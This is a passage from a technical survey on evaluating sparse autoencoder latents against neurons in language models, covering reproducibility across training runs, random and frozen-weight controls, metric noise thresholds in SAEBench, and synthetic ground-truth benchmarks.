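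Weak activations are therefore unreliable, and a label based on a latent's strongest examples doesn't show this. A latent with a high activation in a circuit is much less likely to have this problem. Paraphrasing is also an imperfect test, because a latent that represents a particular wording should switch off when the wording changes. The full neuron basis has no such cutoff, but truncating it would create one.

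### Whether the same units come back after retraining

Labels for latents depend on the particular SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once between encoder directions and once between decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

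SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs for the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and SAEs trained for longer shared a larger one. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs.

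Paulo and Belrose labelled the latents of two SAEs separately, so latents that appear in both have two labels. In one closely matched pair, both labels are about adverbs of frequency such as "often", with detection scores of 0.94 and 0.99. Latents without a match had lower scores on average, but some had excellent labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and scored 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE had a vague label about characters inside longer words and scored 0.56. Someone who had trained only the other SAE would probably not have found a unit for these citations.

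Instability across training runs may matter less for top-ranked latents than for the dictionary as a whole. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents have weak individual effects, so attribution should seldom rank them highly. They also activate mostly on rare surface forms, and their automatic labels reflect this. But groups of them can span the same few dimensions in every run, even though each SAE divides those dimensions into latents differently, so they aren't just noise.

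Neurons don't have this problem as long as the model stays the same. Any two researchers who study Llama 3.1 8B have the same L19/N12056, and they can correct or reuse each other's labels. If one retrains the model itself, however, most neurons don't come back. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation that $i$ had with randomly mixed neurons from the same models:

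$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with a random mixture. The subtraction corrects for the advantage of searching many candidates. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) had a value above 0.5, the threshold for calling a neuron universal. In GPT-2 small, the share was about 4%.

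These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% for latents. Paulo and Belrose retrained the SAE on the same model, whereas Gurnee and colleagues retrained the model itself, which would presumably change an SAE's latents too. Paulo and Belrose also compared weights, while Gurnee and colleagues compared activations.

Among both neurons and sparse autoencoder latents, units that recur across training runs tend to be easier to label. Universal neurons usually have a clear meaning, such as medical text or a comma just before the current token, and they are active less often than other neurons. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* that ablating these neurons significantly changed the predictions of five GPT-2 small models. Most of them, particularly in deeper layers, remained universal between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps, so a label written at one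 of these checkpoints may still apply at a later one.

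## Controls with random directions and untrained models

All these scores depend on the testing procedure as well as the units. A labelling model can find some pattern in almost any set of texts, sparse probing picks the best of thousands of candidates, and RAVEL trains its mask on the right answers. Comparing a score with chance doesn't account for these effects. In a random control, researchers remove whatever the units could have learned about the model, then run the same procedure. If the real units score 0.90 and the control scores 0.87, only the 0.03 difference is evidence that the real units reflect something the model learned.

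Controls for SAEs either randomise the language model and train the SAE normally, or keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE.

### A language model with random weights

Bricken and colleagues tried the first option on their one-layer transformer. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the distribution of weights but destroys what the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents were active on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of them that made much sense.

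Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before training began ("Step 0");
- a model whose weights are all random noise, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix;
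- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that tokens start out as;
- the trained model, with fresh noise in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

The last version should fail, because the same word never looks the same twice to the model.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 latents per SAE and then judged them by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noise embeddings stayed near chance. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models. The main experiments used 100 million tokens per SAE, and a few repeats with a billion tokens gave much the same results.

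It may seem odd that a network that has learned nothing has interpretable latents. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the text. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features, such as which word is present, and $D$ holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The feature directions change, but $z$ is still the same sparse list, so an SAE can recover it about as well as before. Nonlinear layers complicate this, and in toy experiments a random MLP seemed to make its inputs sparser. The paper does not establish which effect matters more in a full transformer.

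The latents themselves fit this explanation. One latent in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model is active on the word "trainers", whether it means tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Its label refers to "people who train others", units of measurement and abbreviations, which sounds more abstract than the latent is. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest kind to label, since the token is the whole pattern, which would explain why random models score so well.

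Heap and colleagues also found a simple measure that does separate the models. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, counted over its strongest examples. The entropy of this distribution is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "trainers" has entropy $H = 0$, and one that is equally active on ten different tokens has $H = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Entropy was highest with noise embeddings, where latents respond to nothing in particular, so it doesn't measure quality on its own. But in the largest trained model, some latents had both high entropy and a good auto-interp score, so they responded to many different tokens in a way that one label could describe. In the random versions, latents with higher entropy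 tended to have worse labels.

The trained model does have latents that a model with random weights lacks, but the average auto-interp score doesn't show this. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. The score also didn't reflect large differences between SAEs. In Pythia-1B, SAEs with 2 latents per residual channel and 4 active at a time reconstructed activations clearly worse than the usual SAEs, which had 64 latents per channel and 32 active, but their auto-interp scores were similar.

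### The same control in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of this control with more of the benchmark's metrics. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one set on the trained model and one on the Step 0 model, again with 100 million tokens. They left out the absorption and unlearning metrics because a random model can't spell or answer biology questions.

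The SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing, SCR and a measure of reconstruction, but only slightly better on auto-interp, where both sets scored far above residual channels. The team notes that it used detection where Heap and colleagues used fuzzing, which might explain some of the difference in results. Still, in both experiments auto-interp hardly separated a trained model from a random one.

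Part of the sparse probing gap comes from the two models rather than their SAEs. An ordinary probe on the whole residual stream was right 94% of the time in the trained model and 84% in the random one. The 84% suggests that a probe can get far on these tasks by recognising individual words. But SAEs on the random model did about as well as its residual channels or worse, whereas SAEs on trained models usually beat the channels easily. So the advantage of latents on this test does seem to depend on something the model learned.

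The random model scored higher than the trained model on TPP, when it should have scored lower. Karvonen and colleagues discount this result because TPP measures changes in a probe's accuracy within one model, and probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. That is a good reason not to compare the two scores, but it doesn't explain why the random model's was higher. A probe that starts at 94% accuracy can lose 44 points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 84% can lose only 34, so a lower starting accuracy should reduce the random model's score.

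A possible explanation is that a probe on a random model has to rely on a few revealing words, such as "dental" for dentists. If each word has its own latent, ablating 20 latents removes most of what the probe uses. A trained model may represent the profession in many more ways, which would make it harder to erase. In that case, a high TPP score partly reflects a crude representation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends against using either TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs, so the gap on SCR is weaker evidence than the gap on sparse probing.

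### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues took the other approach in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the real language model and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. There are three versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and stay fixed. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that the encoder reads from are random and stay fixed. The SAE still learns a threshold for activity and the decoder directions.
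- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions start out random and can move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting direction is at least 0.8. After each training step, any direction that has gone too far is moved back to the limit.

They trained these alongside normal SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B (layers 12 and 19) and Llama-3-8B (layer 16). The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Every SAE trained on 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same settings, and L0 ranged from 80 to 320. The main comparisons used ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, selects the strongest latents across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can differ between tokens.

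The headline result is that the controls matched trained SAEs on auto-interp (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). However, these numbers come from different controls. The averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
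| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single control matched the trained SAE on every evaluation. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL but fell behind on probing. With JumpReLU, the two fully frozen versions reconstructed somewhat better, at about 0.6, still far below 0.85. The frozen decoder's RAVEL score rose to between 0.57 and 0.62 at higher L0.

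"Matched" also overstates the statistical results. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The paper describes roughly a quarter of the probing and RAVEL gaps as not significant, but these counts give 19 of 60, or nearly a third. With three runs per SAE, a real gap could also fail to reach significance.

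RAVEL was hardly informative outside layer 12 of Gemma because the trained SAEs scored little better than an edit that does nothing, which scores about 0.5. They scored 0.51 at layer 19 and 0.53 in Llama, so a control could easily match them. One frozen decoder in Llama scored 0.485 even though it failed to train at all. It explained none of the variance, and a probe on its latents did no better than guessing.

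### How random the controls are

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, but it can learn quite a lot. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, that leaves plenty of room. Let $w$ be a latent's starting direction and $u$ a feature direction perpendicular to it. Training can then move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,u$$

which has length 1, stays within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. So the limit allows a latent to go from unrelated to the feature to strongly aligned with it.

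Korznikov and colleagues argue that the control is nearly random because the chance that any of its latents could reach a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is less than 1 in $10^{300}$. That is true, but a latent may not need to be that close to a feature to do well on these tests. They also tried tighter limits. At 0.95, or about 18°, a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can still reach a cosine of 0.31 with it. At that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and RAVEL to 0.68. The RAVEL score is within the normal variation of the trained SAE's score, so the 37° of movement that the 0.8 limit allows can't be the whole explanation for the control's results.

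A soft-frozen SAE may be best thought of as one that stopped training early. After a tenth of its training, a normal JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their starting points. Karvonen and colleagues separately found that many SAEBench metrics get most of the way to their final values in the first tenth of training. If this interpretation is right, the benchmark mainly measures what an SAE learns early, and it provides little evidence about whether later changes bring latents closer to the model's real features.

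Another problem is that auto-interp and sparse probing use only the latents' activations, which come from the SAE's encoder. The SAEs with frozen and soft-frozen decoders have encoders that train freely, so they have learned when their latents should be active, which is what the two tests measure. Even the frozen decoder's random directions contain some information, because in the best version they were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

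The frozen encoder is the proper control for these two tests, and it did much worse. On auto-interp, half of the test texts activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88. On probing, the frozen encoder scored 0.64. Karvonen and colleagues measured about the same score, 0.65, for single residual channels at the same layer, even though the frozen encoder had 32 times as many units to choose from. The selection effect therefore looks fairly small, at least for directions this random.

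A narrower but still important criticism remains. Good scores on auto-interp and RAVEL are poor evidence that an SAE's decoder directions are the model's own features, because an SAE can score nearly as well when all of its decoder directions stay fairly close to random ones. The paper's synthetic experiment, where the true features are known, also supports this conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

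No published rebuttal seems to have appeared. The forum discussion mentioned above was about random language models, not frozen SAEs. At least one later paper, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, applies a similar idea to a different question. It compares the similarity between SAEs from different training runs with the similarity between random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could look finished while the decoders were within 1.5% of the random level. This problem doesn't affect the shared latents that Paulo and Belrose counted, because they required a cosine of at least 0.7, and the best match among 131,000 random directions in a few thousand dimensions would be below 0.1.

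### The matching controls for neurons

Neurons need controls too, because a neuron basis could also score well for reasons unrelated to neurons. One control applies a random rotation $R$ to the vector of MLP activations $a$ and uses the coordinates of $Ra$ as units. These units contain the same information as the neurons and are equal in number, so any advantage of the neurons must come from the choice of basis. The other control uses the neurons of an untrained model, which shows how much of a neuron's score depends on training. A neuron with random input weights is much like a latent in the frozen-encoder SAE, since both apply a nonlinearity to a random direction, but the SAE's latents have the advantage of learned thresholds.

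Researchers have run parts of this, mostly for other purposes:

- Cunningham and colleagues used random directions as a control for residual channels, with negative activations set to zero in both.
- The random mixtures of neurons that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues used were a control for whether neurons recur across models, not for whether people can label them.
- The MLP with random weights that Ye and colleagues included did about as well as real neurons on absorption, a test that says little about neurons.

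Heap and colleagues' experiments with random models and Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with frozen SAEs scored only SAE latents. Karvonen and colleagues compared the auto-interp scores of Gemma Scope SAEs and MLP neurons, but did not include a random version of the neurons. It is therefore uncertain how much of a neuron's auto-interp score is due to its being a neuron.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a related comparison from OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2. The researchers started with random directions in layer 10, then repeatedly labelled each one and adjusted it to fit its label better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The researchers optimised the directions for the same score they reported, so these directions aren't a random control. But they show that neurons were far from the easiest directions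 to label in that layer.

The evidence that neurons are special is better for circuits. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. This comparison works as a rough control, since the output coordinates are about as arbitrary as a random rotation. But they differ in number from the neurons and sit after the down projection, so a rotated version of the neurons themselves would be a cleaner test. As with the output coordinates, each neuron's effect would spread over thousands of rotated coordinates, so the circuits would probably be large.

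### What it means to beat neurons

In sparse probing at layer 12 of Gemma, a trained SAE scored 0.72 and residual channels scored 0.65, a lead of 0.07 for the SAE. An SAE with a frozen decoder, whose directions are random, scored 0.69 and so kept more than half of that lead. An SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.64, slightly below the residual channels. The lead therefore depends mostly on learning when latents should be active, and little on learning which directions they should write to.

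Soft-frozen SAEs score nearly as well as trained ones on auto-interp, so they would probably beat neurons too, though the scores come from different versions of the test and can't be compared directly. If so, the SAEs' lead over neurons would show that wide, sparse sets of units with trained encoders are easier to label than neurons, but not that their decoder directions are the ones the model uses.

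Whether this matters depends on what the units are for. Someone searching a large body of text for a topic can use a well-labelled latent regardless of where its direction came from. Someone tracing how a model reached its answer needs units that take part in the computation. Neurons do so by construction, even when their labels are useless, but latents need separate evidence that they do.

Such evidence can come from a latent's effect on later parts of the model. Bricken and colleagues point out that training an SAE on MLP activations doesn't use the weights that come after them. If a latent's label correctly predicts which tokens the latent makes more likely, the text alone can't explain the prediction's success, because its accuracy also depends on how the model uses the latent's direction. In their one-layer model, labels of latents predicted these tokens correctly more often than labels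 of neurons did. A latent with a random decoder direction should do no better than chance, so this would be a harder test for frozen SAEs than those used so far.

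## Noise, ground truth and the reliability of rankings

A random control shows how high a score can get without much learning. But if latents score 0.72 and neurons 0.69, we also need to know whether the 0.03 gap is more than chance and whether the higher-scoring units are actually better. David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines both questions for six SAEBench metrics: SCR, TPP, RAVEL, auto-interp and two versions of sparse probing. The standard version of sparse probing uses five datasets, while the newer one, sae-probes, uses the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

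### The smallest trustworthy difference

Most of the metrics involve some randomness, such as the choice of 1,000 latents to sample for auto-interp. Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to be deterministic, so rerunning a metric with the same random seed should give the same number. Such a rerun therefore doesn't show how much the number depends on the seed.

Chanin therefore ran each metric five times, with different seeds, on one public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the five scores. If two SAEs are equally good and each gets a single run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses the t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which allows for this with wider limits than the normal distribution has:

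$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For auto-interp, $s$ was 0.004, so the smallest trustworthy difference is 0.016. Equally good SAEs should differ by more than this in only about 5% of comparisons.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest trustworthy difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
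| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Auto-interp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause score only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |

TPP is the noisiest metric relative to the size of its scores. With 50 latents, the threshold is nearly as large as the score. With 20 latents, the number used for the main SAEBench results, the average score was 0.045 and $s$ was 0.016, which puts the threshold at 0.063, above the average score.

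RAVEL's overall score is much less noisy than the two scores it averages. The standard deviation was 0.019 for the cause score and 0.018 for the isolation score, but only 0.001 for the overall score. The errors must nearly cancel, presumably because a mask that changes the target attribute more often also disturbs the other attributes more. A difference in the cause score alone therefore means little.

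Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs per SAE it becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

or about $2.3\,s$ for three runs and $1.5\,s$ for five. (The paper gives $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which don't follow from its own formula.) This can settle a close call. On sparse probing with one latent, a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.756, against 0.722 for the one with 65,000. If each score came from a single run, the gap of 0.034 would fall just short of the threshold. With five runs each, the threshold is about 0.013, so the smaller SAE does seem to be better on this metric.

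These thresholds cover only the noise in measuring a fixed SAE, and retraining adds more. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, scores on sparse probing with one latent had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three training runs of the same BatchTopK design, about three times what Chanin found for repeated measurement. Someone choosing between two published SAEs can use the thresholds as they are, but showing that one training method beats another requires several SAEs trained with each method.

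### Following SAEs through training

Chanin also argues that a good metric should improve as an SAE trains. To test this, Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 points during training.

Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, auto-interp and RAVEL's overall score improved with training. SCR and TPP with 500 latents got worse for all four SAEs. TPP improved when the test ablated 10 latents or fewer and declined when it ablated 50 or more. SCR with 10 latents declined for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

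Chanin goes too far in saying that the decline at 500 latents implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, because the fitted trends leave out the first 100 million tokens. In a separate check with 10 latents, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on SCR and TPP, while the trained SAE scored 0.21 on SCR and 0.05 on TPP.

The decline could also be real. If an SAE keeps splitting concepts into narrower latents as it trains, ablating a fixed number of latents will remove less of each concept. Training curves alone can't show whether the metric is bad or the SAE is getting worse in some respect.

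A second set of SAEs tested whether the metrics can separate close variants. It had four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single training setting, with three training runs of each. For each of 34 scores, Chanin split the variance into three parts: differences between the versions, differences between training runs of the same version, and fluctuation between checkpoints within a run. The number of interest is

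$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, the share of a score's variance explained by the SAE version exceeded 0.20 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. On the real SAEs, only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20: three measures of reconstruction, the proportion of latents that aren't dead, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. Auto-interp reached 0.16, which is weak evidence that the versions differ. For standard sparse probing with one latent, the version explained 5% of the variance and the training run 71%, so a ranking based on one training run per version would mostly reflect the random seeds.

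These results also call for caution because each version has only three runs. Any steady improvement during training counts as fluctuation between checkpoints, which lowers the share for metrics that respond to training. We also don't know whether the four versions differ in everything the metrics measure, so a metric that shows no difference between them may be accurate.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens. SCR and RAVEL scores fluctuated without a clear trend, TPP hardly changed, and auto-interp scores were sometimes higher with less data. The latents, however, changed a great deal. In BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a latent in the SAE trained on 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from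 50 million. An SAE can therefore nearly reach its final score on several metrics while most of its latents still differ from its final ones.

### Artificial activations with known features

To find out whether a higher score means better units, one needs to know the right answer, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made artificial activations instead. The standard version works as follows:

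1. Pick 16,384 random directions of length 1 in a space with 768 dimensions, and push them slightly apart. These are the features.
2. For each sample, draw which features are active. The most common has a probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent, "animal", is active, and never together with a sibling such as "bird". (The real features have no names.)
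4. Give each active feature a strength $c_i$, typically between 4 and 5, and scale a child's strength with its parent's.
5. Add everything up: $a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$, where $d_i$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a constant vector.

About 34 features are active in an average sample. The SAE receives only $a$ as input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because they assume that a language model also has more features than any SAE has latents.

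They score recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, and averages the absolute cosine between the paired directions. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature it resembles most. Suppose a latent is active on 100 samples, its feature is active on 120, and 80 samples are in both groups. Precision is 80/100 = 0.80, recall is 80/120 = 0.67, and

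$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.67}{0.80 + 0.67} \approx 0.73$$

Matryoshka SAEs performed best among the SAEs, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain information about the features that the SAEs fail to recover, even though the data has exactly the structure SAEs assume.

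Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on both recovery scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed even better and recovered even less.

### Checking the metrics against the known features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, with five designs at seven levels of L0, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. The probing tasks include combinations such as "feature 12 or feature 123", because a human concept may correspond to several features. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and MCC, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

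| Metric | Fewest units | More units | Most units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing on combinations (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks the ground truth fairly well but has trouble separating good SAEs from each other. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also does little to penalise a latent that is active too often, because the probe can set its own threshold. This may be why it agrees less well with F1 than with MCC.

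SCR scores with 10 latents had a correlation of 0.65 with SAE quality. However, Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most common features with their true activations, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. The correlation for 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 depending on how often the artificial features occurred or how much their strengths varied, although each of these variants had only five trained SAEs.

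TPP with 10 latents does not correlate with MCC. With 500 latents the correlation is 0.60, which is hard to reconcile with the decline during training on Gemma, but TPP's correlation with F1 at that setting is −0.49. TPP also correlated more strongly with MCC when the test used features too rare for the SAEs to have learned (0.75 with 100 latents, against 0.46 for common features), so TPP may reflect something other than how well an SAE separates the features it has learned.

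Chanin concludes that people shouldn't use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. The case against SCR seems strong, since it fails with many latents on both Gemma and artificial data, and ranks the perfect dictionary incorrectly with few. TPP with few latents is mostly noise. The evidence on TPP with many latents is more mixed, but not good enough to justify relying on it. The similar SCR and TPP scores that Ye and colleagues found for neurons and SAEs are therefore weak evidence that the two separate concepts equally well.

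This check could not cover auto-interp or RAVEL, because the artificial features have no meaning to describe and no language model uses them. Low noise shows only that these two metrics are repeatable. A simpler check on Gemma supports RAVEL. When Chanin shuffled the decoder rows of a real SAE, RAVEL's overall score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The same test cannot assess auto-interp, which does not use the decoder.

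### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues built a simpler artificial test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They favored the SAEs by matching their settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. In the more realistic version, some features are active in about 6% of samples and others in only one sample in 300,000.

All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK SAEs recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Rarity can't fully explain why the others were missed, because the gap between BatchTopK and TopK was even wider when every feature was equally common. The BatchTopK SAE then explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity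 above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

This clearly shows that an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions. The percentages probably don't carry over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso approximate the overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour as growing with $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions. With 32 features per dimension, the overlap here is about 2.5 times as large as in SynthSAEBench. They estimate that even SynthSAEBench has as much overlap as a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

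Shi and colleagues point out that recovery scores also depend on how latents are matched to features. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka SAEs came last. At an L0 of 20, their average similarity was 0.31, against 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't test TopK, had ranked Matryoshka SAEs first. One likely reason for the difference is that Korznikov and colleagues average over all the true features, including those for which the SAE has no latent, while MCC averages only over matched pairs.

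Still, the general finding has theoretical support. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that SAEs usually can't recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

### What this means for neurons against latents

Suppose neurons score 0.69 and latents 0.72 on standard sparse probing with one unit, each in a single run. The gap of 0.03 is below the threshold of 0.035, so it isn't good evidence that latents are better, nor is it evidence of a tie. With three runs of each, the threshold would drop to about 0.02, and the same gap would be good evidence that latents are better.

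The SAE in Chanin's noise test, however, beat a single residual channel at the same layer by 0.07 (an average of 0.722 against 0.65), which is twice the single-run threshold. The 16,000-latent SAE was even further ahead. The 0.722 and 0.65 come from different projects, but Chanin's sparse probing scores were within 0.01 of the published SAEBench scores on an SAE that both had tested.

These thresholds come from SAEs. Nobody seems to have measured them for neurons, and they could well differ. Auto-interp averages over 1,000 sampled units, so its noise depends on how much individual units vary. If unit scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their average is $0.1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.003$. If neurons varied twice as much, their average would be twice as noisy. In sparse probing, many neurons may be almost equally good candidates for a concept, so a new sample of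 texts could change which one the probe picks. Running both bases on the same texts should cancel some of the noise, but the formula doesn't include this effect. Five runs on neurons would answer most of these questions, and a run of sparse probing takes Chanin less than an hour on one GPU.

Every activation in SynthSAEBench's artificial data is a sparse sum of fixed directions, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. The benchmark is therefore reasonable for comparing SAEs with each other, but it can't compare them with neurons, because the data contain no MLP and so no neurons. Using the data's 768 coordinates as units would give an MCC of only about 0.15, because the feature directions are random, which makes the coordinates as arbitrary as residual channels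 are in theory.

A real MLP could have features that line up with neurons, features spread over many neurons, and computations that aren't sums of directions. Such data might change the ranking of both the metrics and the units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that real features may not be linear directions, and that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation the synthetic data should have. So the finding that sparse probing tracks the ground truth holds for ranking SAEs on data that suit them. We don't know whether it would also rank a set of neurons correctly against a set of latents.

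### How far the metrics agree

A ranking of units is more believable when several imperfect metrics agree on it than when it comes from only one. To measure this agreement, Chanin computed the rank correlation between every pair of metrics, leaving out metrics whose noise was larger than the differences between SAEs. The average correlation was 0.44 for the four SAEs with clearly different designs, but 0.08, or almost no agreement, for the four close variants. Even sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten latents gave partly opposite rankings of the close variants (a correlation of −0.4).

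Four SAEs are very few for a rank correlation, so any single pair of metrics can agree or disagree by chance. The averages are more reliable, but the 0.44 average may be too high because it includes the same metric at several settings as if these were separate metrics.

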